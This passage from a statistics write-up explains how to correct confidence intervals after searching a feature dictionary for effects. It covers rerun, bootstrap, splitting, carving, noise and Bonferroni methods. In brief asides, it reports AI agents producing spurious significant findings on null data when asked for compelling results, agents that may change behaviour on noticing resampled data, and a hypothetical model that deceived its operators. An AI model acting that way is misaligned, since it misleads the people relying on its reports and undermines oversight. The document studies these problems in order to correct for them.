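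A threshold of 4 is the special case where $\pi(t)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $t = 4$, and an exact truncation set is the case where $\pi(t)$ is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. The interval follows from this density by the same calculation as before. Multiplying $\pi$ by a constant does not change the interval, because the constant cancels.

$\pi$ does not depend on the unknown true effects. Those effects influence which z-scores a draw of prompts produces, but given the z-scores, only the search procedure determines the choice. The researcher can therefore learn $\pi$ by running the search on any z-scores she likes and seeing what it picks.

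### Moving the data along a line

*Inference after black box selection* (Markovic, Taylor and Taylor, 2019) turns this into a regression problem with one input. For a feature with an observed z-score of $x$, the method works as follows.

1. Draw about 1,000 trial values of $t$ from normal distributions centred on $x$, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 standard errors, picked at random for each draw.
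2. For each $t$, shift the feature's z-score to $t$ and every other z-score by its correlation with the feature times $t - x$.
3. Rerun the whole search on the shifted data, with fresh randomness if it uses any, and record a 1 if it picks the feature again and a 0 if it doesn't.
4. Fit a smooth curve to the zeros and ones. Markovic and colleagues use a natural spline (a chain of cubic curves) with 10 degrees of freedom, and a probit or logit link to keep the result between 0 and 1.
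5. Multiply the fitted curve by the normal density on a grid of values, rescale, and find the interval.

With a saved table of effects, the shift in step 2 amounts to reweighting the prompts. If $e_p$ is the feature's effect on prompt $p$, and $\bar e$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its effects over the $n$ prompts, prompt $p$ gets the weight

$$1 + \frac{t-x}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{e_p-\bar e}{s}.$$

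The weighted averages then have exactly the required z-scores if the researcher keeps the standard errors fixed. With 400 prompts, the weights stay close to 1. For example, raising a feature's z-score by 2 adds 10% to the weight of a prompt whose effect is one standard deviation above average.

Markovic and colleagues first tried the method on a case where they could calculate the right answer. Each dataset held 100 values with a true mean of zero. The selection rule drew 20 random subsamples of 50 values and reported the dataset if the mean was high enough in more than half of them. For each of 1,000 datasets that passed, they reran the rule 10,000 times and computed a nominal 95% interval.

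| How the interval treats selection | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80.6% |
| Exact large-sample formula for $\pi$ | 95.3% |
| $\pi$ learned with a probit link | 94.9% |
| $\pi$ learned with a logit link | 83.2% |

The logit version was hardly better than no correction, even with 10,000 reruns. This is probably because a logit curve approaches zero more slowly than a probit curve, so it overstates the chance of selection at low z-scores, where there are few reruns to constrain the fit.

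In the running example, slightly overstating the chance of selection can change the conclusion. Suppose the true rule is the threshold of 4, but the fitted curve gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection at every z-score below it. Under the true rule, 42% of selected features with no effect score 4.2 or higher. Under the fitted curve, only 1.3% would, because most of the selected features would have z-scores near zero. For a feature at 4.2, the researcher would therefore report a clear effect where the data show none. Reruns would probably not reveal the mistake. Only about 5 in 1,000 of the trial values in step 1 fall below zero for this feature, and even 1,000 reruns there with no selections would be unsurprising if the true chance were 1 in 1,000. If the researcher knows that the search cannot select a feature below some z-score, she should manually set the curve to zero below that score.

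The method did better on stability selection, a procedure that runs the lasso on many random subsamples and keeps the predictors that the lasso selects often. Each simulated dataset had 200 observations and 100 predictors, 20 of them with real effects. With 1,000 reruns per interval, nominal 90% intervals had 89% coverage with the probit link and 90% with the logit link, while the ordinary intervals had 64%. These figures come from only 50 datasets. Markovic and colleagues judged the method practical for problems with dimensions "in the hundreds".

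### Resampling the data and training a classifier

Liu, Markovic-Voronov and Taylor (2023), in *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping*, vary the whole dataset instead of moving along one line. They use the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the observed one with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all. Applied to a feature search, the method has these steps.

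1. Choose a short list of summary statistics that together determine what the search picks. For a search that only compares average effects, the averages themselves would do.
2. Draw 400 prompts with replacement from the original 400, rerun the search on them, and label the resample 1 if it picks the feature and 0 otherwise. Record the summary statistics.
3. Repeat this 3,000 times.
4. Train a neural network to predict the label from the summary statistics. Liu and colleagues use three hidden layers of 200 units.
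5. Evaluate the network along the line on which the feature's estimate varies and the remainders keep their observed values. This gives $\pi(t)$, and the interval follows as before.

They include the original dataset among the resamples, so at least one has the label 1. If either label makes up less than 10% of the examples, they duplicate those examples until the label makes up at least 20%. Duplication multiplies the network's learned odds by a constant. This constant nearly cancels if selection is rare throughout, but the curve changes shape where $\pi$ is close to 1.

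They tested 90% intervals on five kinds of selection, with 200 simulated datasets per setting.

| Selection | Set-up | Coverage of the ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-the-losers trial | 50 treatments with no effect; the best of the first stage gets a quarter as many patients again | Far too low |
| Lasso | 400 observations, 50 predictors, 10 real effects; selection on a random 80% of the data | Too low |
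| Knockoff filter (adds decoy predictors to limit false discoveries) | Same data, false discovery rate of 20% | Too low |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 20 treatments with 300 observations each, 8 real effects of 0.9 to 3.5 standard errors | Too low, especially for weak effects |
| Repeated testing | Two groups of 100, adding 50 to each until a t-test gives p < 0.1 | Almost zero when the groups do not differ |

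Liu and colleagues report that their intervals reached the intended 90% coverage in all five cases. With 200 datasets, the standard error of a coverage estimate near 90% is about 2 percentage points, so a true coverage of 87% could easily have gone unnoticed.

The drop-the-losers trial resembles a search for the top-ranked feature, followed by some extra prompts for the winner. By direct calculation, the ordinary interval's coverage is about 28%. An interval from the second-stage patients alone is valid, but it is 2.2 times as long as the ordinary one because it uses only a fifth of the winner's data. The rerun intervals were shorter than this second-stage interval, and they became shorter still when Liu and colleagues averaged over the possible values of the winner's first-stage average instead of holding it fixed, since this conditions on less. In the lasso simulation, the rerun intervals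 were again shorter than those from the unused 20% of the data. They were about as long as those from a method designed specifically for the lasso, so using a more general method added little length in that case.

None of these simulations involved more than 50 candidates, though, and a dictionary has thousands.

### Does a feature search meet the assumptions?

The coverage guarantee of Liu and colleagues requires the estimate and the summary statistics to be approximately jointly normal. Averages over 400 prompts usually are, except for rarely active features. A threshold in standard errors removes the worst of these features, provided each feature's standard error is computed from its own effects. A feature with equal effects on $k$ prompts and none elsewhere has a z-score of about $\sqrt{k}$, and unequal effects only lower it, so a feature needs at least 16 active prompts to reach a z-score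 of 4. However, the normal distribution is still a poor approximation for an average that rests on 16 prompts at four standard errors from its centre, and a conditional interval depends on that part of the distribution.

The summary statistics must also determine the choice, and there must be few enough of them for a network to learn how the choice depends on each one. These requirements conflict in a large dictionary. If the search ranks all the features, the summary has 16,384 numbers, and 3,000 labelled resamples are too few to train the network.

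The bootstrap makes this harder because it adds a second layer of noise. Suppose no feature has any effect. In the original data, an average of 0.5 features would reach a z-score of 4. In a resample, each z-score varies around its observed value, which is itself noisy, so the variance across the dictionary doubles and about 38 features reach 4. The largest z-score averages 5.6 instead of 4.0. This does not matter for a plain threshold, which depends only on the feature's own score. A ranking or a Benjamini–Hochberg rule also depends on the other features' scores, so the network would be trained on sets of scores quite unlike the observed one and would have to extrapolate to it. The line method of Markovic and colleagues avoids this problem because the remainders stay at their observed values and the curve has a single input, but it over-conditions somewhat.

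The method also assumes that the selection probability changes smoothly with the data. With a fixed threshold the probability jumps, and fitting a smooth curve to the jump gives the wrong interval for features near the threshold. If the fitted curve spreads the jump at 4 over a normal curve with a standard deviation of only 0.1 standard errors (0.0025 nats), the lower end of the interval for the feature at 4.2 moves from −14.3 to −9.6. The grid causes a similar error. Liu and colleagues use 100 points over 20 standard errors, so neighbouring points are 0.2 standard errors apart, as far as this feature is from the threshold. The method is better suited to randomised searches, such as repeated ranking on random halves, because their selection probability is smooth.

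If the search has no randomness, every rerun at a given $t$ gives the same answer, so the researcher can find an edge by bisection, without fitting a curve. She takes one z-score at which the search picks the feature and one at which it doesn't, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the switch. Twenty reruns narrow a range of 10 standard errors to a hundred-thousandth of one. She should also run the search on a coarse grid of z-scores, in case the feature qualifies in several separate ranges.

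Finally, enough reruns have to pick the same feature. This is easy when a threshold is used and the label concerns a single feature. The feature at 4.2 passes again in 58% of resamples, and the one at 6.0 in 98%, which still leaves about 70 failures in 3,000. If the label requires the same complete list, a match rarely happens. If ten reported features all scored 4.2, the chance that all ten pass again is 0.4%, or 13 resamples in 3,000, and nearly all of those would also add features with no effect. The label should therefore record only whether the search picks that one feature.

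### The cost of a rerun

A researcher can rerun the search from the saved table of effects without running the model again, because the effect of an ablation on one prompt does not depend on the other prompts in the sample. The table takes up about 26 megabytes. A bootstrap resample is a set of 400 whole-number weights that count how often each prompt was drawn, and a move along the line is a set of weights close to 1. Each rerun multiplies the table by the weights, which takes 6.6 million multiplications, and then applies the selection rule. Three thousand reruns take about 20 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The line method needs separate reruns for each reported feature, so a list of 100 features takes minutes.

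If she saved only the averages, she has to repeat the 6.6 million ablations, but only once. Repeating them for each of 3,000 resamples would take about 20 billion model runs and produce the same numbers each time.

A search that filters first is an intermediate case. Suppose it ablates only the 500 features that respond most to the task, which takes 200,000 runs. In some reruns, a feature that she never ablated will pass the filter, and measuring its effects on the 400 prompts will take 400 new runs. If she saves those results too, the total can never exceed the 6.6 million runs of the full table. A search that ablates features in combination, as many circuit searches do, has no such limit in practice.

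Rerunning a selection rule can take much longer when a language model takes part in the selection. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) studies AI agents that choose and carry out a statistical analysis on their own. In some of the experiments, choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000 times as long as running it.

### Generative models and replayed agents

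Liu and Panigrahi (2025), in *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps*, learn the estimate's conditional distribution directly instead of computing the selection probability. They simulate datasets for an assumed value of the true effect, rerun the selection on each, and keep the estimates from datasets that lead to the observed choice. On these estimates they train a normalizing flow, a neural network that uses invertible steps to transform the estimate's ordinary distribution into its distribution after selection. Running the flow backwards turns the observed estimate into one to which standard tests apply. For a confidence interval, they vary the assumed effect during training and give it to the network as an extra input. This is a form of simulation-based inference, which uses simulations from a model in place of a likelihood that can't be written down.

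Liu and Panigrahi also bound how much coverage an imperfect fit can lose. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the true conditional distribution and the learned one is at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible effect, coverage falls short by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one percentage point through this bound therefore requires a divergence of at most 0.0002.

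In one simulation, a sequence of F-tests chose the degree of a polynomial, and the flow-based intervals reached their nominal 95% coverage. Another version added a little noise to the selection step to allow a comparison with a form of data splitting, whose intervals were 1.5 to 2 times as long as the flow-based ones. In another example, cross-validation chose the lasso's penalty, and the lasso then chose the predictors. The flow corrected for the choice of penalty, and an existing exact method corrected for the lasso's selection. An analysis that ignored the choice of penalty found a significant coefficient, but the full correction did not.

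Training a flow on accepted simulations is unsuitable for a strict threshold on a large dictionary. Liu and Panigrahi used 2,500 accepted simulations to train and check each flow. With a threshold of 4 and a true effect of zero, collecting that many would take about 79 million reruns. Neufeld and colleagues describe conditioning by simulation in general as "typically quite inefficient". The two earlier methods avoid most of this waste because they learn only $\pi$ and take the rest of the density from a formula.

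Gunsilius and colleagues argue that all of these methods make assumptions that are too strong when the selector can look at anything. Liu and colleagues require a short list of normally distributed statistics to determine the selector's choice, but an agent reads the raw files. Liu and Panigrahi need the hypothesis under test to specify how to simulate everything else in the files, and it does not. Bootstrapping is also risky, because an agent may notice the duplicated rows and change its behaviour.

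The problem they address is severe. They gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. To correct a reported p-value of $p$, Gunsilius and colleagues draw smaller samples from the data without replacement and run the reported analysis on each. They separate the samples in which it gives a p-value of at most $p$ from the rest, and replay the agent on some of each kind. If the agent chooses the same analysis with frequency $a_1$ in the favourable samples and $a_0$ in the others, the corrected p-value is

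$$p_{\text{sel}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}.$$

For example, if $p$ is 0.01 and the agent returns to its analysis in 60% of the favourable samples and 20% of the others, the corrected value is 0.029. In their simulations, the correction lowered the false positive rate to near the nominal 5%.

The method gives a p-value for one hypothesis, so an interval would require repeating the correction for many assumed effects. The method also assumes that the agent's preference for favourable data is about the same in the smaller samples as in the full one. It further assumes that the agent would choose the same analysis reasonably often if the true effect were zero, which a threshold of 4 standard errors rules out. The method is better suited to a later step, in which an agent picks a few features from a shortlist.

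### Judgement calls and automated labels

Most feature searches include at least one step that is not a calculation on the table of effects. Whether the researcher can rerun that step depends on what she recorded.

| Step | Can she script it? | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsampling or cross-validation | Yes | The code and the saved effects |
| Choice of layer by a stated criterion | Yes | The effects for every layer she considered |
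| Choice of layer for unrecorded reasons | No | – |
| Labels from a language model | Yes, at a cost | The same model version, instructions and source texts |
| A person reading top activations | No | – |

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of feature. Suppose the researcher searched two layers and reported the one with the strongest single feature, which scored 6.0. The best feature in the other layer scored 5.8. If the estimates are independent, the feature at 6.0 had to beat 5.8 to be reported, so its interval is −12.5 to 7.5 instead of 3.6 to 8.0. The feature at 4.2 keeps its original interval, because its layer would have been reported without it. A script can reproduce all this from the two tables, but the selection can't be rerun if she tried several layers months ago and no longer knows which ones or why she chose this one.

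Automated labels are noisy, but noise alone does less harm than one might expect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* studies a common pipeline in which one language model explains what a feature responds to and another scores the explanation. It measures noise with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For detection, the steadiest of the four scoring methods, the correlation in the small model Pythia-160M was 0.82 when only the wording of the explanation changed and 0.18 when the example texts were randomly redrawn. For another method, the correlations were 0.86 and about zero. Most of the noise therefore comes from which texts the models are shown.

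Whether the interval has to account for the labeling step depends on where the texts used for labeling come from. If they come from a separate collection, the researcher can leave the step out of the correction, as with a filter that used separate prompts, however erratic the labels are. Even choosing features by lottery would only multiply the selection probability $\pi$ by a constant. If the texts come from the discovery prompts, the labels share the noise in the measured effects, and every rerun has to include new labels. Scoring 250 features takes at least 500 calls to a language model, so 3,000 reruns would take at least 1.5 million calls. If the search keeps the ten best features and the ranking is close to chance, a given feature will reappear in only about 4% of the reruns. The provider may also withdraw or update the model, after which nobody can rerun the original search.

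Selection is hardest to rerun when a person chooses features by reading their top activations. She cannot read thousands of altered versions of the same texts, and she would remember the earlier ones if she tried. Liu and colleagues place subjective choices by researchers outside the scope of their method. More generally, *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) calls inference with a completely unknown selection function "ill-posed". We cannot tell from the data whether an estimate of 0.105 nats comes from a feature with a true effect of that size and a reader who keeps everything, or from a feature with no effect and a reader who keeps only features with large estimates.

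Blinding solves the problem where it is possible. If the reader sees texts from a separate collection and no effect sizes, her choice is independent of the errors in the effects, as with automated labels. Alternatively, a language model can do the reading, which a script can then replay, but its instructions must be fixed before anyone sees results. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude prompts that a researcher revises in response to the output, because each revision is a human choice that no script can repeat.

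If the reader has already chosen features with the effects in view, the researcher can still calculate how biased the reader would have to be to overturn a finding. In the formula of Gunsilius and colleagues, the corrected p-value is at most $p$ times $a_1/a_0$ when $a_1$ is the larger of the two. After the correction for the threshold of 4, the feature at 6.0 has a p-value of 0.00003. Even if this ratio were 100, meaning the reader was 100 times as likely to keep a feature with no effect when it scored 6.0 or more as when it scored between 4 and 6, the p-value would be at most 0.003. The feature at 4.2 has a p-value of 0.42 after the threshold correction alone.

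## Using fresh prompts, or adding noise to the search

A researcher who can get more prompts may not need a conditional likelihood. She can search on one set of prompts, ablate only the chosen features on a new set, and compute the textbook interval from the new effects. The errors in those effects are independent of her choice, so the interval has its stated coverage however she chose the features, even if she relied on a hunch that no script could reproduce. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, note that geneticists customarily find variants in one group of people and confirm them in another.

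Measuring two features on 400 fresh prompts takes 800 ablations, compared with 6.6 million for searching the dictionary. Each feature then gets an interval of ±0.049 nats, the same as if the researcher had chosen it before the search. She could match the width of the conditional intervals with far fewer prompts.

| Observed z-score | Length of the conditional interval (standard errors) | Fresh prompts that give the same length |
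|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 20.0 | 15 |
| 4.5 | 9.3 | 71 |
| 5.0 | 5.9 | 178 |
| 6.0 | 4.3 | 328 |

The normal approximation would be poor with only 15 prompts, but with 50 the interval would still be only slightly more than half as long as the conditional interval at 4.2.

### Splitting a fixed set of prompts

The comparison is closer if the researcher has only her 400 prompts. Suppose she searches on a random 200 and measures the chosen features on the other 200. The standard error on the held-out half is 0.035 nats, so the interval is ±0.069 nats, and its full length is 5.5 full-data standard errors. Conditioning on all 400 prompts gives a shorter interval for features with z-scores above about 5.1. But she can't choose the better method for each feature after seeing the z-scores, because the search has then used every prompt and left none to hold out.

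Splitting the prompts also weakens the search, because a threshold of 4 standard errors rises from 0.10 to 0.14 nats. A feature with a true effect of 0.15 nats passes in 60% of draws, compared with 98% when the search uses all 400 prompts. If she keeps the cutoff at 0.10 nats instead, about 38 features would pass in a dictionary where none has an effect, compared with 0.5 when the search uses all 400. Most of them would fail on the held-out half, but about one would still get an interval entirely above zero.

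### Prompts that are scarce or not really fresh

For some behaviours, new prompts are hard to get. If a model has deceived its operators in 60 recorded incidents, the researcher cannot write a 61st transcript that belongs to the same population. With the running example's standard deviation, searching all 60 at a threshold of 4 finds effects above 0.26 nats. If the researcher searches only 30, the search finds effects above 0.37 nats, and estimates from the other 30 have intervals of ±0.18 nats. Small sets of prompts that experts wrote by hand have the same problem. A language model can produce more prompts in the same style, but the average effect on those may differ from the average on the originals. It is safer to generate all the prompts at once and set some aside at random.

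When prompts share wording, a held-out half can be less independent than it looks. Suppose the 400 prompts combine 20 templates with 20 countries, and differences between templates account for 20% of the variance in a feature's effect. If the researcher splits the prompts at random, both halves contain nearly all the templates. The two halves' errors in estimating the effect over all possible templates then have a correlation of 0.71, so the held-out half shares most of the chance error that got the feature selected. Splitting by template removes this correlation, but the standard error from ten held-out templates is 0.077 nats instead of 0.035. Fithian and colleagues give spatial data and time series as cases where no independent split may exist.

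Readers of a published study often have only a table of estimates and standard errors, without the prompts. If the table lists only the features that passed selection, the only correction they can make from it is one based on a conditional likelihood.

### Data carving

Splitting the data wastes any information in the search half beyond what was needed to choose the features. Fithian and colleagues point out that splitting conditions on all the data in the search half, when conditioning on the choice alone would be enough. They prove that under fairly general conditions some other valid test is more powerful than one based on splitting. In their alternative, data carving, researchers choose features using part of the data and then estimate the features' effects from all of it, conditional on the choice.

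For a threshold, the formula is simple. Let the search use $n_1$ prompts and hold back $n_2$, and let $x$ be the z-score from all the prompts together. The average on the search part equals the full average plus an independent error with a standard deviation of $\gamma = \sqrt{n_2/n_1}$ full-data standard errors. If the researcher selects features whose search average is at least $c$ full-data standard errors, the density of $x$ after selection is

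$$f(x;\theta) = \frac{\varphi(x-\theta)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-c}{\gamma}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta-c}{\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}\right)}.$$

This is the general conditional density, except that the selection probability changes smoothly instead of jumping. Liu and colleagues derive the same expression for their drop-the-losers trial, where $c$ is the runner-up's first-stage average.

Neufeld and colleagues explain the gain through Fisher information. Let $S$ be the choice of feature and $C$ everything that a method holds fixed, which includes the choice. The information in the data $Y$ about the effect divides into three parts:

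$$I_Y = I_S + \mathbb{E}\big[I_{C\mid S}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[I_{Y\mid C}\big].$$

The middle part is the information lost to over-conditioning, and only the last part can be used for the interval. The middle part can be large under splitting, because $C$ is then the entire search half, but carving can reduce it to zero.

For the running example, with a cutoff of 0.10 nats in every case, the information left about a feature that passes is as follows.

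| True effect (standard errors) | Search all 400, then condition | Split in half | Search half, then carve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 prompts | 200 | 215 |
| 2 | 46 | 200 | 231 |
| 4 | 145 | 200 | 273 |
| 6 | 355 | 200 | 350 |

Carving is never worse than splitting and comes close to full conditioning for the strongest feature. However, it needs a selection rule that the researcher can write down or rerun, so it doesn't work when a reader selects features by judgement. Neufeld and colleagues warn that software for it is not readily available. *Carving model-free inference* (2018) extends the method to the few largest of many effects without assuming that the data are normally distributed.

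### Adding noise before choosing

The carving formula involves the held-back prompts only through $\gamma$, the size of an independent error in the search. The researcher can create that error herself. Tian and Taylor (2015), in *Selective inference with a randomized response*, analyse a rule that reports an average only if its z-score plus a random number exceeds 2. In a feature search, she would add a separate random draw to each z-score, apply the threshold to the noisy scores, and estimate the effects from the original scores. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\gamma$, the density is the one above. Conversely, *Bootstrap inference after using multiple queries for model selection* (2016) treats a search on part of the data as a noisy search on all of it, to make carving practical for data that need not be normal.

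Tian and Taylor prove that adding normal noise leaves at least a fraction $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$ of the information, however unlikely the selection was. Noise as large as the standard error ($\gamma = 1$) leaves at least half, the same as holding back 200 prompts, and noise half as large ($\gamma = 0.5$) leaves at least a fifth, the same as holding back 80. In the running example, with a threshold of 4 on the noisy scores, the intervals shrink quickly as the noise increases.

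| Standard deviation of the noise (standard errors) | Features expected to pass if none has an effect | Interval at 4.2 | Interval at 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −14.3 to 5.7 | 3.6 to 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.8 to 5.7 | 3.7 to 8.0 |
| 1 | 38 | 0.9 to 5.8 | 3.7 to 7.9 |

The smaller amount of noise shortens the interval at 4.2 by two thirds and adds only two or three useless features to the list. The larger amount gives a somewhat better interval but a much worse list. Tian and Taylor likewise found in a regression simulation that a small amount of noise, which barely changed the choice of predictors, cut the rate of missed effects from 0.2 to below 0.05. At the same quality of selection, added noise missed almost half as many effects as carving, and both did better than splitting.

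Noise also helps when the data are not normal, which matters for features that fire rarely. Tian and Taylor construct a case in which each observation is −1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, so the true mean is −0.5 and passing the threshold is extremely rare. The truncated-normal correction stays wrong even with unlimited data, because it relies on the shape of the distribution's far tail. Adding noise from a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, fixes this. When the true mean was −1, the averages that passed a plain threshold clustered just above it, while those that passed the noisy version moved towards −1 as the sample grew. *Post-ADC Inference* (2026), which covers data that an algorithm chose to collect, adds noise for a related reason, to avoid unstable interval lengths.

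The drawback is that two researchers with the same prompts can report different features because they drew different random numbers. Fixing the random seed before the search makes the result reproducible. Trying several seeds and keeping the most interesting list adds a round of selection that the formula does not cover.

### Thinning and fission

Gaussian data thinning also uses random numbers, but divides each estimate into two independent ones, so any search is allowed. For an estimate $Y$ with standard error $s$ and a chosen fraction $\epsilon$, the researcher draws $\zeta$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)s^2$ and computes

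$$Y^{\text{sel}} = \epsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y^{\text{inf}} = (1-\epsilon)Y - \zeta.$$

She searches on the first and estimates from the second. For the feature with an estimate of 0.150 nats, if $\epsilon = 0.5$ and the draw is 0.010, the two parts are 0.085 and 0.065. Doubling each restores the original scale, giving 0.170 for the search and 0.130 for the estimate. The interval is 0.130 ± 0.069 nats, the same length as with a held-out half.

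Thinning needs only estimates and standard errors, so a reader could apply it to a published table if the table lists every feature, not just the selected ones. If the features being compared have correlated errors, the added noise must have the same correlations. A researcher who has saved each feature's effect on every prompt can do this by drawing one random number per prompt and using the same 400 numbers to weight every feature's deviations from its average effect.

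The two parts are independent only if $s$ is right. If the true standard error is $s_0$, their covariance is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)(s_0^2 - s^2)$, so understating the standard error leaves some of the winner's curse in place. Neufeld and colleagues met a similar problem when they thinned real counts of gene activity. They clustered cells of a single type and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the clusters. The p-values were closer to correct than without thinning but still too small, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distributions.

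Data fission drops the requirement of independence. The researcher searches on $Y^{\text{sel}}$ and then uses the distribution of $Y^{\text{inf}}$ given $Y^{\text{sel}}$. This covers cases that thinning can't, such as single yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the outcome is whether an ablation changed the model's answer, which happens with probability $\mu$. She flips each outcome with a known probability $p$ and searches on the flipped record. By Bayes' rule, a prompt that the flipped record marks as changed really did change with probability

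$$\frac{\mu(1-p)}{\mu(1-p)+(1-\mu)p}.$$

A matching formula covers the prompts marked as unchanged, and the two formulas together give a likelihood for $\mu$ from the true outcomes. Neither formula depends on the selection rule, so the selection can use human judgement here too. Neufeld and colleagues caution that estimating the parameter from such distributions can be surprisingly difficult, and that the user has less control over how much information goes to each stage. With hundreds of prompts, the average of yes-or-no outcomes is usually close enough to normal to use thinning.

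### A comparison on regression trees

Neufeld and colleagues compared several of these methods on regression trees, which divide data into regions with similar outcomes. They simulated 1,000 datasets at each of three signal strengths, each with 200 observations and 20 predictors. A tree chose four regions, and each method produced a 90% interval for the average outcome in each region. They also scored how well the chosen regions matched the true ones.

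All the methods reached 90% coverage, except that the uncorrected one did so only with the strongest signal. Conditioning on the full data chose the best regions but sometimes gave extremely wide intervals, especially with weak signals. Splitting occasionally gave infinite intervals, because a chosen region could contain no held-out observations. A similar problem can arise with a feature that responds to only five of 400 prompts, since all five land in the search half in about 3% of random splits. Thinning avoided infinite intervals by keeping a fixed share of the information about every region.

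For the same quality of selection, adding noise to the tree algorithm and then conditioning gave narrower intervals than splitting or thinning, and the intervals narrowed further as the signal grew. This is good evidence for adding noise when the researcher knows the selection rule. But every method in the simulation used the true noise variance, and the outcomes were exactly normal, so the simulation does not show how much sparse features or poor standard errors would reduce this advantage.

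### Bias that a split cannot remove

All of these methods assume that the measurement is right on average. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show what happens when it isn't. They study decisions based on a fitted model, such as which city should receive which refugee. Of 55 papers they surveyed in the journal *Management Science*, 53 used a fitted model to estimate how much the chosen decisions would help. If $\hat\pi(t \mid X)$ is the chance that the chosen policy gives option $t$ to a person with characteristics $X$, and $R(X,t)$ is the model's error for that pair, the estimated benefit is wrong on average by

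$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi(t \mid X)\,R(X,t)\big].$$

The search tends to select options for which $R$ is positive. Fitting a second model to separate data removes this bias if $R$ comes from sampling noise, but repeats the error if $R$ arises because the model is wrong or oversimplified.

In their simplest example, the outcome rises in a straight line with the size of a treatment until just before the maximum dose, then drops to zero. A straight-line model fits nearly all the data well and selects the maximum dose. If the drop begins at 95% of the maximum dose, the model predicts 97.5% of the best possible outcome at the maximum, while the true outcome is zero. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so every split gives the same line and the same wrong prediction. They also construct a case in which the model has the right form, but a penalty on large coefficients creates a bias that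 persists across splits. In a simulation of refugee placement where no assignment could raise employment, standard methods estimated gains of around 60%.

Bastani and colleagues do not discuss interpretability, but ranking features by gradient scores has the same structure. The average gradient score of a feature is its true ablation effect plus an approximation error, and both halves of the prompts share that error. Suppose true effects vary across features with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats and approximation errors with a standard deviation of 0.025, both normal, independent and centred on zero. A feature whose average score is 0.15 nats then has an expected true effect of

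$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2+0.025^2}\times 0.15 = 0.12 \text{ nats}.$$

A held-out gradient score would confirm the 0.15, and the conditional likelihood would fail in the same way.

The remedy is to use the gradient only for ranking and run real ablations on the held-out prompts. Bastani and colleagues note that the bias does not arise when researchers directly measure the average outcome of each of a few options, as they do when they run real ablations on a short list of features. Errors in the gradient can still make the researcher miss a strong feature, but they no longer inflate the effects she reports.

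Agreement between halves is therefore weak evidence that an effect matters. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, prove a version of this for models trained on separate data. Both models can share a faint pattern that comes from the learning algorithm, and a rule based only on how well the pattern replicates will keep it however faint it is. Gao and Sun therefore also require a minimum strength. A researcher can do the same by choosing, before the search, the smallest effect she would consider important.

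### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether she can get more prompts and whether she can write down how she chose.

1. **If more prompts are available from the same population,** she searches on all the prompts she has and measures the chosen features on new ones. For a 95% interval of $\pm w$, she needs $(1.96\,\sigma/w)^2$ new prompts, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. An interval of ±0.02 nats takes about 2,400, or 4,800 ablations for two features, which is less than 0.1% of the cost of the search. If she revises the search after seeing the new results, those prompts become discovery prompts.
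2. **If the set is fixed and a person's judgement enters the choice,** she holds prompts back before anyone looks, keeping shared templates together. To find an effect $\tau$ with 90% probability at a threshold of $c$ standard errors, the search needs $((c+1.28)\,\sigma/\tau)^2$ prompts. For an effect of 0.15 nats and a threshold of 3, that is 204 of the 400, and the remaining 196 give intervals of ±0.07 nats. A threshold of 4 would take 310 and leave intervals of ±0.10. Thinning is an alternative when a split might leave too few relevant prompts on one side, provided the estimates are close to normal.
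3. **If the set is fixed and she can script the rule,** she adds noise of about half a standard error before choosing and conditions on the noisy choice. Carving does the same job if she has already searched on only part of the data.
4. **If the search has already used every prompt and no more are available,** she conditions on the selection event and marks features close to the cutoff as uninformative.

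## Corrections that cover the whole dictionary at once

A researcher whose search has used every prompt can widen the intervals for all 16,384 features until they are likely to all contain their true effects. If they all do, so does the interval for the feature she picked, whatever her reason for picking it. She therefore does not have to condition on the selection event.

### Simultaneous intervals

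The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the features. Each interval may miss with a probability of 0.05/16,384, about 3 in a million, so the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%, however the estimates are correlated. The half-width in standard errors is

$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{0.05}{2\times 16{,}384}\right) = 4.67,$$

or 0.117 nats, compared with 1.96 standard errors for the textbook interval.

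| Observed z-score | Textbook interval | Conditional on passing 4 | Bonferroni interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 2.2 to 6.2 | −14.3 to 5.7 | −0.5 to 8.9 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 | −3.0 to 6.3 | −0.2 to 9.2 |
| 6.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 3.6 to 8.0 | 1.3 to 10.7 |

The Bonferroni interval is shorter than the conditional one for z-scores below about 4.5 and longer above that. For the feature with a z-score of 6.0, it is more than twice as long.

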